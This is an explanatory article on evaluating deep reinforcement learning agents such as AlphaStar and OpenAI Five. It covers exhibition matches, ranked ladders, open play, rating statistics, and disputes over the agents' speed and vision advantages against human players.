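# Evaluating and interpreting deep reinforcement learning agents in large, partially observed, real-time games

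## The games, the agents and the questions an evaluation has to answer

A real-time strategy game is a video game in which opposing players gather resources, build up forces and fight over a map without taking turns, so play continues while a player thinks. StarCraft II, from Blizzard Entertainment, is a standard example. Dota 2, from Valve, is a closely related game in which each player controls a single character as part of a team. Both games have full-time professional players, and in both, each side sees only part of the map.

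In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals at StarCraft II. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2. Each is an *agent*, a program trained to play the game. DeepMind and OpenAI used deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network plays a very large number of games and training adjusts it towards the choices that earned reward.

Game programs had beaten champions before AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes how chess programs such as Deep Blue combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores each position. AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, combined search with learned networks. Chess and Go suit look-ahead because both players see the whole board and the rules fix exactly what each move does. At each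 step, the networks in AlphaStar and OpenAI Five turn what they have observed so far directly into an action, without search during play.

### How the two games work

Competitive StarCraft II is usually played one-on-one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a few workers. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, break winning down into four tasks: accumulating minerals and gas, constructing production buildings, amassing an army, and eliminating all of the opponent's buildings. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour, and the effect of an early choice, such as which building to construct first, may appear only when the armies meet much later. Players have to manage their economy, bases and technology (*macro*) while controlling individual units in fights (*micro*).

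The *fog of war* hides the areas of the map that a player's own units cannot see. To learn what the opponent is building, a player must send a unit to look, which players call scouting. The screen also shows only a small part of the map in detail, through a camera that the player moves, beside a coarse overview map. StarCraft II includes built-in computer opponents at ten levels of difficulty, and the top three cheat with extra resources or extra vision. All the built-in opponents follow handwritten rules, and Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues describe their strategies as narrow and easy to exploit, so a win over them is limited evidence of skill.

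In Dota 2, two teams of five play on a square map with bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one *hero* with its own abilities. Weak units called *creeps*, which no player controls, walk in streams towards the enemy base. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that strengthen their heroes. Towers and other buildings guard the way to each team's main structure, the *ancient*, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's ancient. Teammates share what they see, and fog of war hides the rest of the map. Before play begins, the teams take turns choosing heroes. At the time of OpenAI Five, the normal pool had 117 heroes.

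The table compares Dota 2 and StarCraft II with chess and Go. The figures for chess, Go and Dota 2 come from the OpenAI Five paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). The figures for StarCraft II come from the AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues).

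| Game | Length of a game | Choices at each step | What the program observes at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 80 moves | about 35 | about 1,000 values |
| Go | about 150 moves | about 250 | about 6,000 values |
| Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) | about 20,000 steps | 8,000 to 80,000 | about 16,000 values |
| StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | thousands of actions | about 10²⁶ | up to 512 units and buildings with their attributes, plus map grids |

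Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, which gives about 20,000 steps per game. The range of choices comes from averages for each hero, which Berner and colleagues counted in the two games against the world champions. Heroes with more spells and items have more options. The count for StarCraft II is so large because a single AlphaStar action specifies one of several hundred command types, the group of units that will carry it out, a target, and the time until the next observation. From 60 units, a player can form 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, different groups.

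The action counts in that column do not measure difficulty. The 2017 paper on StarCraft II gave about 10⁸ possible actions, compared with AlphaStar's 10²⁶, because it counted the clicks of a point-and-click interface. Many of AlphaStar's actions also have nearly the same effect, as Vinyals and colleagues point out. Still, the counts in the column are too large for either agent to try its possible actions one by one.

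### Policy, value and memory

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the loop that such agents share. At each step, the environment, here the game, sends the agent an observation. The agent updates an internal state and picks an action, and the game moves on. Occasionally the agent receives a reward, a number that is positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones. Training changes the agent to increase the expected sum of rewards.

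An agent chooses its actions with a *policy*, a function that maps what it has observed so far to the probabilities of its next actions. Because the agent draws each action from those probabilities, it may act differently in two identical situations, so a single game is only one sample of how it plays.

A *value function* predicts how much reward is still to come if the agent goes on playing by its current policy. In symbols, for a policy π and a state *s*,

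V_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the expected value, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. For AlphaStar the basic reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, all at the end of the game and without a discount. A value of 0.5 then amounts to a 75% chance of winning, leaving draws aside. OpenAI Five used a discount, and over the course of training its makers stretched the period over which future rewards count from 60 seconds to 840.

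The value function mainly helps with training, and AlphaStar does not need it afterward. A player who wins after thousands of actions sees only the final result, which doesn't show which actions led to the win. This problem is called *credit assignment*. The value function predicts the result throughout the game, so training can reinforce the actions after which the game went better than predicted.

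*Partial observation* means that a player sees only part of the game's true state. In chess, the board shows everything that bears on the next move, but in StarCraft II the right action can differ between two identical screens. Suppose a scout saw a factory for flying units three minutes ago and has since died. The player should prepare for aircraft even though the screen no longer shows any sign of them. As Murphy explains, a policy that uses only the current observation therefore plays worse than one that uses the history of observations and actions.

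In theory, the ideal summary of that history is a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to every possible true state of the game. The agent revises these probabilities with each observation by Bayes' rule. An agent with a belief state could act as well as the hidden information allows, but computing one is infeasible in a large game. Keeping only the last few observations takes little computation, but the agent would soon lose track of a factory it saw three minutes ago. The usual solution is a *recurrent network*, which carries a list of numbers from each step to the next and updates it with every new observation. Both AlphaStar and OpenAI Five use a common type called *long short-term memory*, or LSTM. OpenAI Five's LSTM has 4,096 units and contains 84% of the network's roughly 159 million adjustable parameters.

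The game interface helps the agent a little with keeping track of what it cannot see. AlphaStar's list of units leaves out enemy units in the fog but can keep a snapshot of enemy buildings. When an enemy hero goes out of sight, OpenAI Five keeps receiving the last observation of it, along with the time since it was last seen. The LSTM has to hold anything else the agent remembers about what is hidden, as well as any guess about what the opponent will do next. Berner and colleagues write that strong play requires such inference and opponent modelling, among other things. Murphy cautions that recurrent policies typically do not plan actions to gain information, because they do not explicitly represent uncertainty, although such behaviour can emerge from some kinds of training. An agent that scouts may therefore have learned to do so for the information, or it may only have picked up the habit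 from human games.

### The training of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

An agent's practice opponents most often come from the agent itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) characterizes *self-play* by an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so the games stay informative. But because the agent only has to beat itself, it can forget how to counter strategies that its current copy no longer uses. It can also cycle through the same strategies, because StarCraft II is *non-transitive*, meaning that strategy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

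AlphaStar's makers first trained a network to imitate people by predicting each action in 971,000 recorded human games, all by players from roughly the top 22%. They also fed the network a summary of the strategy that the human had followed, such as the first 20 units and buildings, so that it learned many styles rather than one average style. They then used reinforcement learning, penalizing the agent whenever its action probabilities drifted from those of the imitating network and, in some games, giving it extra rewards for following a randomly drawn human strategy. Vinyals and colleagues justify this reliance on people with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. It will at first do worse whenever it builds aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft worthwhile. The opponents came from a *league*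 of agents that included saved earlier versions and *exploiters*, which were trained only to beat particular other agents. A main agent spent 35% of its games on plain self-play and most of the rest on past players, chiefly those it found hardest to beat. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players.

OpenAI Five learned from self-play without recorded human games. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, to keep it from forgetting what it had learned. Copies of one network controlled the team's five heroes. Wins are too rare to learn from quickly, so the developers added *shaped rewards*, extra points for things that players generally agree are good, such as gaining gold and experience, staying healthy and destroying buildings. Winning the game earned 5 points and destroying a barracks earned 6, but every reward except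 the one for winning shrank over the game, and after 30 minutes a barracks was worth about 1.3. The system subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side's gain was the other's loss. Fixed scripts handled several jobs that a human player does: choosing the order in which heroes buy items and improve abilities, choosing which items they keep at hand, and controlling the courier that delivers purchases. The agent supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and the developers removed a few items that let a player control several units at once. Training lasted ten months, during which the developers changed the network or the game rules more than twenty times without starting again.

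Both agents thus drew on human knowledge. AlphaStar took its repertoire of strategies from records of human games, while OpenAI Five got its human knowledge through its list of rewards and its scripts. Berner and colleagues think the rewards probably influenced OpenAI Five's style of play, so any unusual behaviour may result from the rewards and not reflect a discovery about Dota 2.

DeepMind trained agents for a smaller game, Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents together from screen pixels and game points, and let each agent's internal rewards evolve. They measured the agents' strength in a tournament, then gave two professional game testers twelve hours to find a way to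 beat them, and separately compared the agents' reaction times with those of people. These experiments measure different things, and evaluations in the larger games need to keep them separate too.

### What "how good is it?" can mean

The best evidence of **strength against typical opponents** is many games against people the agent's makers did not select, on a ranked online ladder or in open play. AlphaStar's final rating put it above 99.8% of ranked human players, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games. These figures apply only to the opponents each agent faced and the version of the game it played, which was limited to four maps for AlphaStar and 17 heroes for OpenAI Five.

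Recent work on a different kind of player, programs written by language models, shows how much the opponent pool matters. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding models develop StarCraft II controllers that play without calling any model. Three controllers by the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, each played 16 games against the strongest cheating level of the built-in opponents, and they won 5, 12 and 16. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave models one hour to write a program for the older StarCraft: Brood War. GPT-6 Astra ranked first there too, and the models in third to fifth place won 37 to 39% of their games against the full roster. Against the three strongest programs written by people, GPT-6 Astra won 7% of its games. The two projects used different games and working times, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but they show that beating the computer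 means little unless we know which computer opponent was used.

Exhibition matches with professionals directly test an agent's strength against the best players, but they are short. OpenAI Five beat the world champions by two games to none, and an agent exactly as strong as its opponent would win both games one time in four. Berner and colleagues also acknowledge that one such match does not prove that the agent has a broad understanding of what human players can come up with. They opened the agent to the public partly for that reason.

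**Strength against an opponent who is looking for a weakness.** An agent can beat most opponents and still lose to one who studies it, so this needs a separate test. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock does well against people who favor scissors but loses every round to anyone who notices and switches to paper. Always throwing paper is the *best response*, the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. *Exploitability* is how much a fixed policy loses against its best response, compared with perfect play. A finished agent usually plays with frozen parameters, so a human can study it while it learns nothing. Ladder games provide little evidence of exploitability because opponents come and go. AlphaStar also played under an anonymous account, and Vinyals and colleagues state that their ladder test did not directly measure how the agent would hold up under repeated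 play. The relevant evidence comes from people who play the same agent repeatedly and from exploiters that researchers train against it. Either can prove that a weakness exists, but a failed search shows only that this searcher did not find one in the time available.

**Physical limits.** A program can issue commands faster and more precisely than a person can, and it may see more of the map at once. Vinyals and colleagues write that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers, and they consulted professional players when setting AlphaStar's limits on speed and camera use. Measurements of reaction time and command rate can describe the gap between agent and human, but finding out how much of the agent's success depends on that gap requires changing a limit and measuring the effect on the win rate.

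**Strategy.** A win rate does not show how an agent wins, and two agents with the same rating may play very differently. People who know the game can describe an agent's habits from recorded games, but its purpose is harder to establish. Berner and colleagues ask whether OpenAI Five plans to attack a tower or just deals the most damage it can over the next few seconds; from outside, both may look the same for a while. Researchers can remove part of the training and see which behaviour disappears. They can also train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict facts about the game, such as whether a building will soon fall, from the agent's internal state. If the prediction works, the information is present in the network, but finding out whether the policy uses it requires intervening on the network.

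## Matches against people: exhibitions, ranked ladders and open play

Developers have tested agents against people in arranged matches with professionals, on ranked online ladders, and in games open to anyone. These settings differ in who plays, how many games each person plays, and what players know about their opponent, so the same agent can look stronger in one than in another.

### Exhibition matches

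In December 2018, AlphaStar played two Team Liquid professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that it beat each of them 5–0, with another week of training between the two matches. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. DeepMind counted MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO specialised in Zerg, but he had also reached Grandmaster, the ladder's top league, with Protoss. DeepMind drew the agents from its training league without replacement, so a player who spotted a weakness in one game faced a different agent in the next.

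In those games AlphaStar could read the details of every visible unit on the map at once. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, as people do. This version was almost as strong as the original on the company's internal leaderboard, but in a follow-up game MaNa beat a prototype of it that had trained for only seven days. One loss is weak evidence about the effect of the camera, since even a player who wins 80% of the time sometimes loses.

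If an agent has the same chance *p* of winning every game, it wins *n* games in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting *p*ⁿ to 5% gives the lowest *p* that is still reasonably plausible after *n* straight wins. This is 74% for ten wins, 55% for five, and only 22% for two, as in OpenAI Five's match with the world champions OG. So the 5–0 win over MaNa is just enough to show that the agents were better than he was under the conditions of that match.

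The calculation assumes that the games are independent and that the human plays equally well in all of them, which is doubtful when a professional meets an unfamiliar kind of opponent. MaNa said afterwards that he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. Such habits may not work against a program, and a player needs time to replace them, so a short match probably favours the agent.

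OpenAI Five has a longer record against strong teams. Berner and colleagues list its major matches and their special rules. In a *draft*, the usual way of choosing heroes, the teams take turns picking them. In a *mirror match*, both sides play the same heroes.

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Team of Dota 2 commentators | 2–1 | Several couriers; draft, with the audience picking in the lost game |
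| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Several couriers; draft |
| August 22–23, 2018 | Pain Gaming and "Chinese Legends", one game each | 0–2 | Heroes set in advance |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Heroes set in advance twice, draft once |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Heroes set in advance once, draft once, mirror match twice |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Draft |
| April 13, 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Draft |

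The agent was still training throughout this period, so the results in the table come from different versions of it. The rules changed as well. In early August the teams had several couriers to deliver their purchases instead of the usual one. Two weeks later, the usual rule applied again, and OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the game's annual championship. Those losses could reflect the stricter rule, the opponents or the preset heroes, and two games are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

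All three of OpenAI Five's wins in August 2018 ended within 25 minutes, and all five of its losses lasted more than 35. Berner and colleagues describe an early style built on large group fights. The agent won quickly if the fights went well, but fell far behind if the other team avoided them. By October it could also win long games. Two of its three wins over Team Lithium took more than 48 minutes.

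From October onwards OpenAI Five won all twelve listed games, against four professional teams. By the same calculation as before, the lowest plausible chance of winning a game is 78% after twelve straight wins, but this figure is rough because the games involved several versions of the agent. The streak is better evidence than the two games against OG. OpenAI went into its public match after ten private wins in a row. Developers who can test in private can wait until their agent is winning before they play in public, and a reader who sees only the public match can't tell how many earlier ones went badly. Readers can check this for OpenAI Five because the published list includes its losses.

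An exhibition can also be much longer. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-game match in Stratego, a turn-based board wargame in which players cannot see the types of each other's pieces. The agent Ataraxos played the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer over three weeks, which gave him time to rest and prepare. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for every win and $50 for every draw, and he knew that the agent would not adapt to his play. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If the games had been independent and the players evenly matched, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in fewer than three of every 10,000 such series. None of the AlphaStar or OpenAI Five exhibitions gave a professional so many games against one fixed version.

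### AlphaStar on the ranked ladder

On a ranked ladder, an automatic matchmaker pairs players of similar skill and adjusts their ratings after each game. Strong players therefore meet strong opponents and win only about half their games once their ratings have settled, so their skill shows in their rating rather than their win rate. StarCraft II's ladder runs on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which gives each player a *match-making rating*, or MMR.

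Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar on Battle.net at three stages of training, with a separate agent for each race. Agents trained only to imitate people played 30 games per race on new accounts. The midpoint agents, after 27 days of league training, also started on new accounts and played 60 games per race. They were no longer anonymous after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped the test while their ratings were still rising, so those ratings are probably too low. The final agents, after 44 days of league training, played 30 games per race, using several accounts partly to make them harder to identify.

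The matchmaker chose opponents from players who had opted in to the experiment, as most players on the ladder had. They knew they might meet AlphaStar but could not identify it by its account name. Blizzard had changed the ladder's seven maps a few weeks earlier, and instead of retraining AlphaStar, DeepMind had it play only on the four maps that had stayed in use. This was a modest concession, because human players also have to accept only four of the seven.

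To turn the final results into ratings, Vinyals and colleagues used the probability model behind Battle.net's own numbers. A player with rating *r* beats an opponent with rating *r*ᵢ with probability

P(win) = Φ((*r* − *r*ᵢ)/568),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Equal ratings give a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives 57%, and a lead of 568 gives 84%. The number 568 comes from 400 × √(2 + *u*² + *u*ᵢ²), in which *u* and *u*ᵢ express how unsure the system is about the two ratings. DeepMind set both to 0.1, the lowest value that Battle.net uses. It then chose, for each agent, the rating that made the agent's actual wins and losses most probable, treating the games as independent.

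Thirty games give only a rough estimate of such a rating. If an agent and its opponents are equally good, its win rate over 30 games has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 percentage points. Between near-equals, the formula converts 100 rating points into 7 percentage points of win rate, so this standard error corresponds to 130 rating points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, or roughly ±250 points. The range shrinks with the square root of the number of games, to about ±180 for 60 games and ±100 for 200.

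The table applies this range to the final ratings. Its last column gives the formula's prediction for games against a player rated 6,334, the rating DeepMind calculated for TLO from his recent ladder games.

| Agent | Rating | Approximate 95% range | Predicted wins against a 6,334 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 6,025 to 6,525 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 5,800 to 6,300 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 5,585 to 6,085 | 19% |

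The Protoss and Terran ranges overlap substantially, so chance could account for the order of those two agents. The gap of 440 points between Protoss and Zerg is about 2.4 times its standard error, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large. The sample is too small to support finer comparisons. For example, the Protoss agent won all its games against Terran players, but that may mean only about ten games, since its 30 games were spread over three opposing races.

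Even allowing for chance, all three agents were far better than ordinary players. The agents trained only to imitate people had an average rating of 3,699, which already placed them above 84% of players, and the bottom of the Zerg range is almost 1,900 points higher.

DeepMind checked its rating calculation on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, while the average rating Battle.net had reported for him was 6,336. Chance alone can move a 200-game rating by 100 points, so the two numbers probably agree this closely because they reflect the same wins and losses. The check shows that DeepMind applied the rating model correctly, but it does not make a rating from 30 games any more precise. A comparison of actual win rates with rating gaps gives better support for the model itself, since both AlphaStar and human players rated above 6,000 followed the predicted curve closely.

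The claim that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players refers to about 90,000 people on the European server who had played enough in recent months for Battle.net to place them in a league. The remaining 0.2% is about 180 people. Full-time professionals are a small part of any such group, so an agent can reach a very high percentile and still be weaker than the players it would meet in a tournament. For example, the Protoss agent is predicted to be nearly equal to a player at TLO's level, with a plausible range of 29% to 63% of games won, and the Zerg agent is predicted to lose to such a player four times out of five.

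These predictions are hardly comparable with the 5–0 result of December 2018, because TLO was playing his second race in that exhibition and the earlier AlphaStar worked under looser limits on its actions and vision. In early 2019, DeepMind's internal estimates put its camera-using Protoss agent above 7,000 MMR. The final Protoss agent was rated lower, but it was a different agent with tighter limits, so its rating doesn't prove the earlier estimate wrong. The gap is still a reason to be wary of human-scale ratings that a developer estimates in-house.

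Vinyals and colleagues chose anonymous play to keep the conditions roughly constant. Anonymity also made the ladder a poor test of exploitability, because players who think their opponent is human have no reason to look for a program's weaknesses.

Sokota and colleagues raise the same objection to the online test of DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego agent. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website in 2022. By then most players had moved elsewhere, and those who remained were far below the top level. They did not know that they were playing a program, or that its strategy was fixed, so any weakness would persist from game to game. At the 2023 Stratego world championship, where people knew what they were playing, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it. AlphaStar's ladder opponents were much stronger relative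 to other players of their game, but the objection about anonymity applies to both tests.

### Longer records on the Generals.io ladder

More recent evidence comes from Generals.io, a browser game similar to StarCraft II but much smaller. Players spread armies over a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and try to capture the opponent's base. They see only their own cells and the ones next to them, and both sides move at the same time, every half second.

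Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, describe an agent that played 4,700 games against people and reached the top 25 of the one-on-one ladder, which they put at the top 0.003% of players. It won about 10% of its games against the top five, so a high ladder rank does not show that an agent can match the best players.

Its successor also beat top players. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) kept one fixed version of the new agent on the ladder from April 8 to June 8, 2026. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts and came first in all ten weekly standings. Its win rate was lower against stronger opponents, falling from 88% against people rated below 80 to 70% against those rated 100 or more.

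The overall average of 82.5% depends heavily on who happened to play. One player, Mithraaaa, was the opponent in 249 of the 1,147 games, and another was the opponent in 130.

This concentration does, however, help show how the agent fares in repeated play. The Generals.io community regards Mithraaaa as the best player of all time. The agent won 189 of their 256 games, seven of which were played after the two-month period. Mithraaaa had many chances to find a trick that works against a fixed policy, but still lost about three games in four. A breakdown by date would show whether Mithraaaa was catching up. Against shimatetsu, who had reached the same top rating, the agent won 32 games and lost 18. If the two were evenly matched, the agent would do at least that well about 3% of the time.

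The weekly standings alone don't show whether the agent was the strongest player on the ladder. The site displays a cautious rating, equal to its estimate of a player's skill minus three times the uncertainty of that estimate. Because the uncertainty falls with every game, frequent players rise even if they don't improve. Straka and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratings of all 14,616 players from the period's 173,776 ranked games.

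One of the rating systems Straka and colleagues used was Elo, which is also used in chess. After each game, Elo changes a player's rating by *K* times the difference between the actual and the expected result. A larger *K* gives recent games more weight. With *K* at 10, a rating reflects roughly the last 40 games, and with *K* at 40 only the last ten. The agent came first at every setting. They then resampled the days of play at random many times to see how easily chance could have changed the order. Another player tied or overtook the agent in 0.3% of these trials with *K* at 10, in 6% with *K* at 20 and in 25% with *K* at 40. Among thousands of players, someone is usually on a good run, which cannot be distinguished from lasting skill in a rating that reflects only a few recent games.

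A second rating system, OpenSkill, also ranked the agent first, with a 98 to 99% chance of being the strongest when compared against the 571 players with at least 100 games. That chance fell to 65 to 72% when Straka and colleagues assumed that uncertainty about players grows while they are away. The direct results against the top two players are more convincing evidence because they don't depend on any of these choices.

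The size of the agent's advantage over people is also hard to determine. No opponent had a rating above 109. A curve fitted to all its games against people suggests that it would win half the time against someone rated 132. When the curve is fitted only to opponents rated 90 or more, that rating is 123, with a plausible range from 108 to 217. Nobody plays at those levels, so games against people cannot determine how large the advantage is.

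### Open play: OpenAI Five Arena

Five days after the match with OG, OpenAI opened its agent to the public to see whether unusual play could beat it consistently. The event, OpenAI Five Arena, ran online from April 18 to 21, 2019, and 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 and lost 42, an often-quoted win rate of 99.4%.

In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game. People often quit when they were losing, and some left right after an unfavourable choice of heroes, before the main game began. OpenAI Five never quits, so Berner and colleagues counted every abandoned game as a win for it. Without these games, the record is 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

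Both figures are inexact, because the higher one includes a few games that people left for technical or personal reasons and the lower one excludes many that the agent was about to win. The choice between them matters little, because even if the human teams would have won one in ten of the games they abandoned, OpenAI Five's win rate would still have been about 95%.

The mix of opponents matters more, because OpenAI Five played whichever teams entered, whereas Battle.net matched AlphaStar with players of similar strength. An agent could reach the same 99.4% win rate by beating thousands of amateur teams while winning only half its games against a handful of excellent ones. Teams played an average of 2.3 games each, which left them little time to study the agent.

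The losses were also concentrated. All 42 came against 29 teams, fewer than 1% of those that took part, and one team won ten games in a row. If humans had the same 1% chance of winning every game, they would win all ten games in a given run about once in 10²⁰ tries. That team must have been far better than the typical entrant or had found an approach that worked repeatedly. The other 28 successful teams had at most 32 wins between them, so nearly all of them won only once.

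The run of ten wins is more informative than the average for the question Berner and colleagues set out to answer. The 99.4% win rate describes how OpenAI Five does against an ordinary entrant. The streak shows that at least one team could beat it reliably, and a fixed agent cannot adapt in response. The streak alone does not show whether the team won through general skill or by exploiting a particular weakness in the agent. Weaker teams could test this by copying the team's approach, and if they also began to win, that would indicate a weakness in the agent. Four days left little time for the approach to spread this way.

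### Assigned opponents: the Capture the Flag tournament

On ladders and in open play, people choose whether to take part and how often. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) removed part of that choice by running a tournament. They randomly matched 40 human players with agents and with one another, both as opponents and as teammates. The games used newly generated maps that neither the people nor the agents had seen.

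Jaderberg and colleagues report that teams of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. A human player beat a pair of agents only with an agent as a teammate, and even then the estimated chance of winning was 5%. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. The agents also reacted faster than people. When the developers trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, strong human players won 21% of their games against them and intermediate players won 12%.

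Because assignment was random, the tournament's result doesn't depend on which people kept coming back, as the result on Generals.io did. But it covers only players like the participants, who had experience with first-person games and played in changing combinations, not as practised teams.

The two professional game testers did play as a practised team. They could talk to each other, and they always faced the same pair of agents. Even after twelve hours, they won only 25% of the games and drew 6%.

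The testers did better when the map stayed the same. IEEE Spectrum reports that on one complex map, which the agents had not trained on, two professional testers beat the agents after only six hours of practice, having learned which routes the agents preferred and how to avoid them. DeepMind described this result in a supplementary document for the press but left it out of the paper in *Science*. In the main tournament, the map changed from game to game, so no one could have learned the agents' routes in this way.

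## Speed, sight and precision: whether people and agents play under the same conditions

A player of a real-time game can win with a better plan, or by carrying out an ordinary plan faster and more exactly than the opponent. Better control of the units can by itself decide a battle between equal armies. Suppose each player has ten identical units, and each unit has 100 points of health and deals 10 points of damage per second. The first player has all ten units fire at the same target and picks a new target whenever one dies, so one enemy falls every second. The second player's units spread their fire evenly. After ten seconds the second army is gone. It dealt 100 points of damage in the first second, 90 in the next and so on, or 550 in all. That is 55 points for each unit of the first army, so none of them has died.

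Units in StarCraft II choose targets sensibly enough that the difference is usually smaller, and a person can easily give one order a second. Managing fights on three fronts while pulling every damaged unit out of range takes far more orders, and each must land in exactly the right place. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) points out that simple StarCraft II bots have long been able to control dozens of units individually in a fight, although they could not beat a highly skilled person. A program can therefore have superhuman control of its units without much strategy.

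### The complaint about AlphaStar's first matches

When DeepMind released AlphaStar's games against TLO and MaNa in January 2019, it said that the agent acted at about human speed. Many viewers objected that AlphaStar had won because it controlled units faster and more accurately than any person could. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa checked this objection against the recorded games.

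A player's speed is usually measured in *actions per minute* (APM). In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower both on average (180 APM to MaNa's 270) and in their busiest five seconds (495 to MaNa's 615).

The commands behind those peaks were very different. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by repeatedly switching between two *control groups*, sets of units or buildings that a player assigns to a key. One held his workers and the other his main building, and he mostly gave them no new orders. He may have been warming up his fingers or keeping an eye on two things at once. Korzekwa tested the effect of such commands in two games against the built-in opponent. Adding useless clicks in one of them raised his average from 50 to 130 APM, but both games went about equally well.

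AlphaStar's action rate peaked near the end, in the fight that probably decided the game. In a few seconds it moved its units into MaNa's base while keeping them close together, concentrated their fire on his most vulnerable units, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and then attacked his workers. It also gave a few orders at its own base. A player who saves actions for such moments can act much faster than the opponent during them and still have a low average rate.

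Korzekwa therefore compared speeds in combat. He used the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa and 15 recorded games between professionals, chosen to include players StarCraft fans considered exceptionally fast. He took about ten five-second peaks in speed from each game, roughly half of them from fights.

The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but in combat most of their peaks fell between 200 and 350. One winner's highest combat peak in the sample was 215. Some combat peaks were above 350, but these included useless clicks or orders to produce new units. One professional, Serral, kept up 600 APM for ten seconds just after two battles, and about a third of those commands came from holding down a key. Korzekwa could not say with confidence that anyone exceeded 400 to 450 APM in real combat orders.

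Without wasting clicks, AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 actions per minute (APM) or more in every game it won. Korzekwa found 14 stretches of combat in which it averaged over 400 APM for five seconds, and six in which it averaged over 500 APM for more than five seconds.

He concludes that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that the agent probably won because of it. The first conclusion is better supported. The evidence shows that in the fights AlphaStar won, it controlled its units faster than people do, but not how those fights would have gone at 300 actions per minute. Strategy also helps decide which army is larger and where the armies meet.

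The measurements are rough too. Korzekwa judged by eye whether a player was fighting, and he does not consider himself an expert on the game. His software could also misplace commands by a few seconds, which matters when each window lasts only five seconds. But he looked for fast players, which should have made the gap look smaller.

Actions per minute (APM) doesn't measure precision. AlphaStar specified which units to command and the coordinates of its targets, so it never misclicked or hit the wrong key. At the same APM, it got more done than a person who sometimes makes these mistakes.

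AlphaStar also needed fewer actions to see what was happening, since in the first ten games it had no camera to move and could read a unit's details without selecting it. This made it easier to fight in several places at once, which AlphaStar did very effectively against MaNa.

To Korzekwa, the version with a camera, which MaNa beat in the follow-up game, seemed less likely to split its forces and worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. That fits the idea that the camera was a handicap. But this version had trained only about as long as the agents that played TLO, which lost 94% of their games in DeepMind's training league against the agents that had beaten MaNa. MaNa may also have found a flaw that the earlier agents shared. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most, but a single game can't show how much each of the three factors mattered.

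### DeepMind's revised limits

For the ladder test later in 2019, DeepMind set new limits. A monitoring layer between the agent and the game let through at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window.

AlphaStar also had to use a camera in all its games. For an enemy unit outside the camera's view, it received only the unit's presence, owner and location. It had to move the camera to a place before it could build there.

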